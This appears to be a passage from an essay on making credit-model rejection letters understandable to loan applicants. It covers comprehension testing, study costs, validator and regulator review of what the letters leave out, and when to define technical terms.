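Loan applicants range from statisticians to people who struggle to read a letter. An average score on the comprehension test could hide poor results in the second group, so the lender should also set a pass mark for people with little education or experience of credit. Those who want more detail could ask for the table of weights. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found that the people involved in developing a model negotiate what interpretability means in practice. Applicants are easy to overlook in these negotiations because they don't work for the lender. A consumer organisation could represent them, for instance by helping to write the test questions.

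Different versions might contradict each other, but the lender can reduce this risk by generating them all from the same calculation. In this example, the validator can confirm that they agree by converting the weights on p and q back to card use and income and checking the order of the reasons in the letter. Reconciling the readers' interests is harder. An applicant who knows the $1,080 threshold could borrow $420 from a friend, pay down her card the day before applying, and return the money a week later. The lender could prevent this by using her average balance over a year, but would then have to explain the average in the letter.

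Testing may cost less than lenders fear. Smith and colleagues paid participants $6.25 for a survey of about 20 minutes. At that rate, a test with 100 people would cost $625 plus fees and staff time, and the lender would have to test only the template, not every letter. Recruiting the right people is harder. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students could stand in for doctors in some studies because they share formal knowledge of medicine, but they warn that a study of loan explanations may not be realistic unless participants have similar life experience to the applicants. People who have never worried about being refused a loan might read the letter differently.

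A more serious problem is that a simple letter can pass the comprehension test while leaving out something important. Suppose the model uses the default rate in the applicant's postcode, but the letter gives only "your postcode" as the reason. She could answer every question about the letter correctly without learning that the model used the default rate. Someone who can see the model therefore has to check the letter as well. The validator could do this before the lender sends any letters, and the regulator could repeat it on a sample. They should ask whether anything missing from the letter would give the applicant a new reason to object. Learning about the default rate would give her one, though learning that the model used the logarithm of her income probably wouldn't.

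Finally, people can learn new terms, but not from a lender that uses only familiar words. Phillips and colleagues note that what people find meaningful changes as they gain experience with a system. A loan officer who sees hundreds of cases a year could learn what log-odds are and then add up the contributions herself. An applicant may read only one letter, so a new term is worth defining for her only if she can use it elsewhere. "Card use" might meet that test, since other lenders are likely to consider it too, but q would not. If the lender is unsure about a term, it could send half of the test participants a letter that defines it and the other half a letter that avoids it, and keep the version that more people can use.
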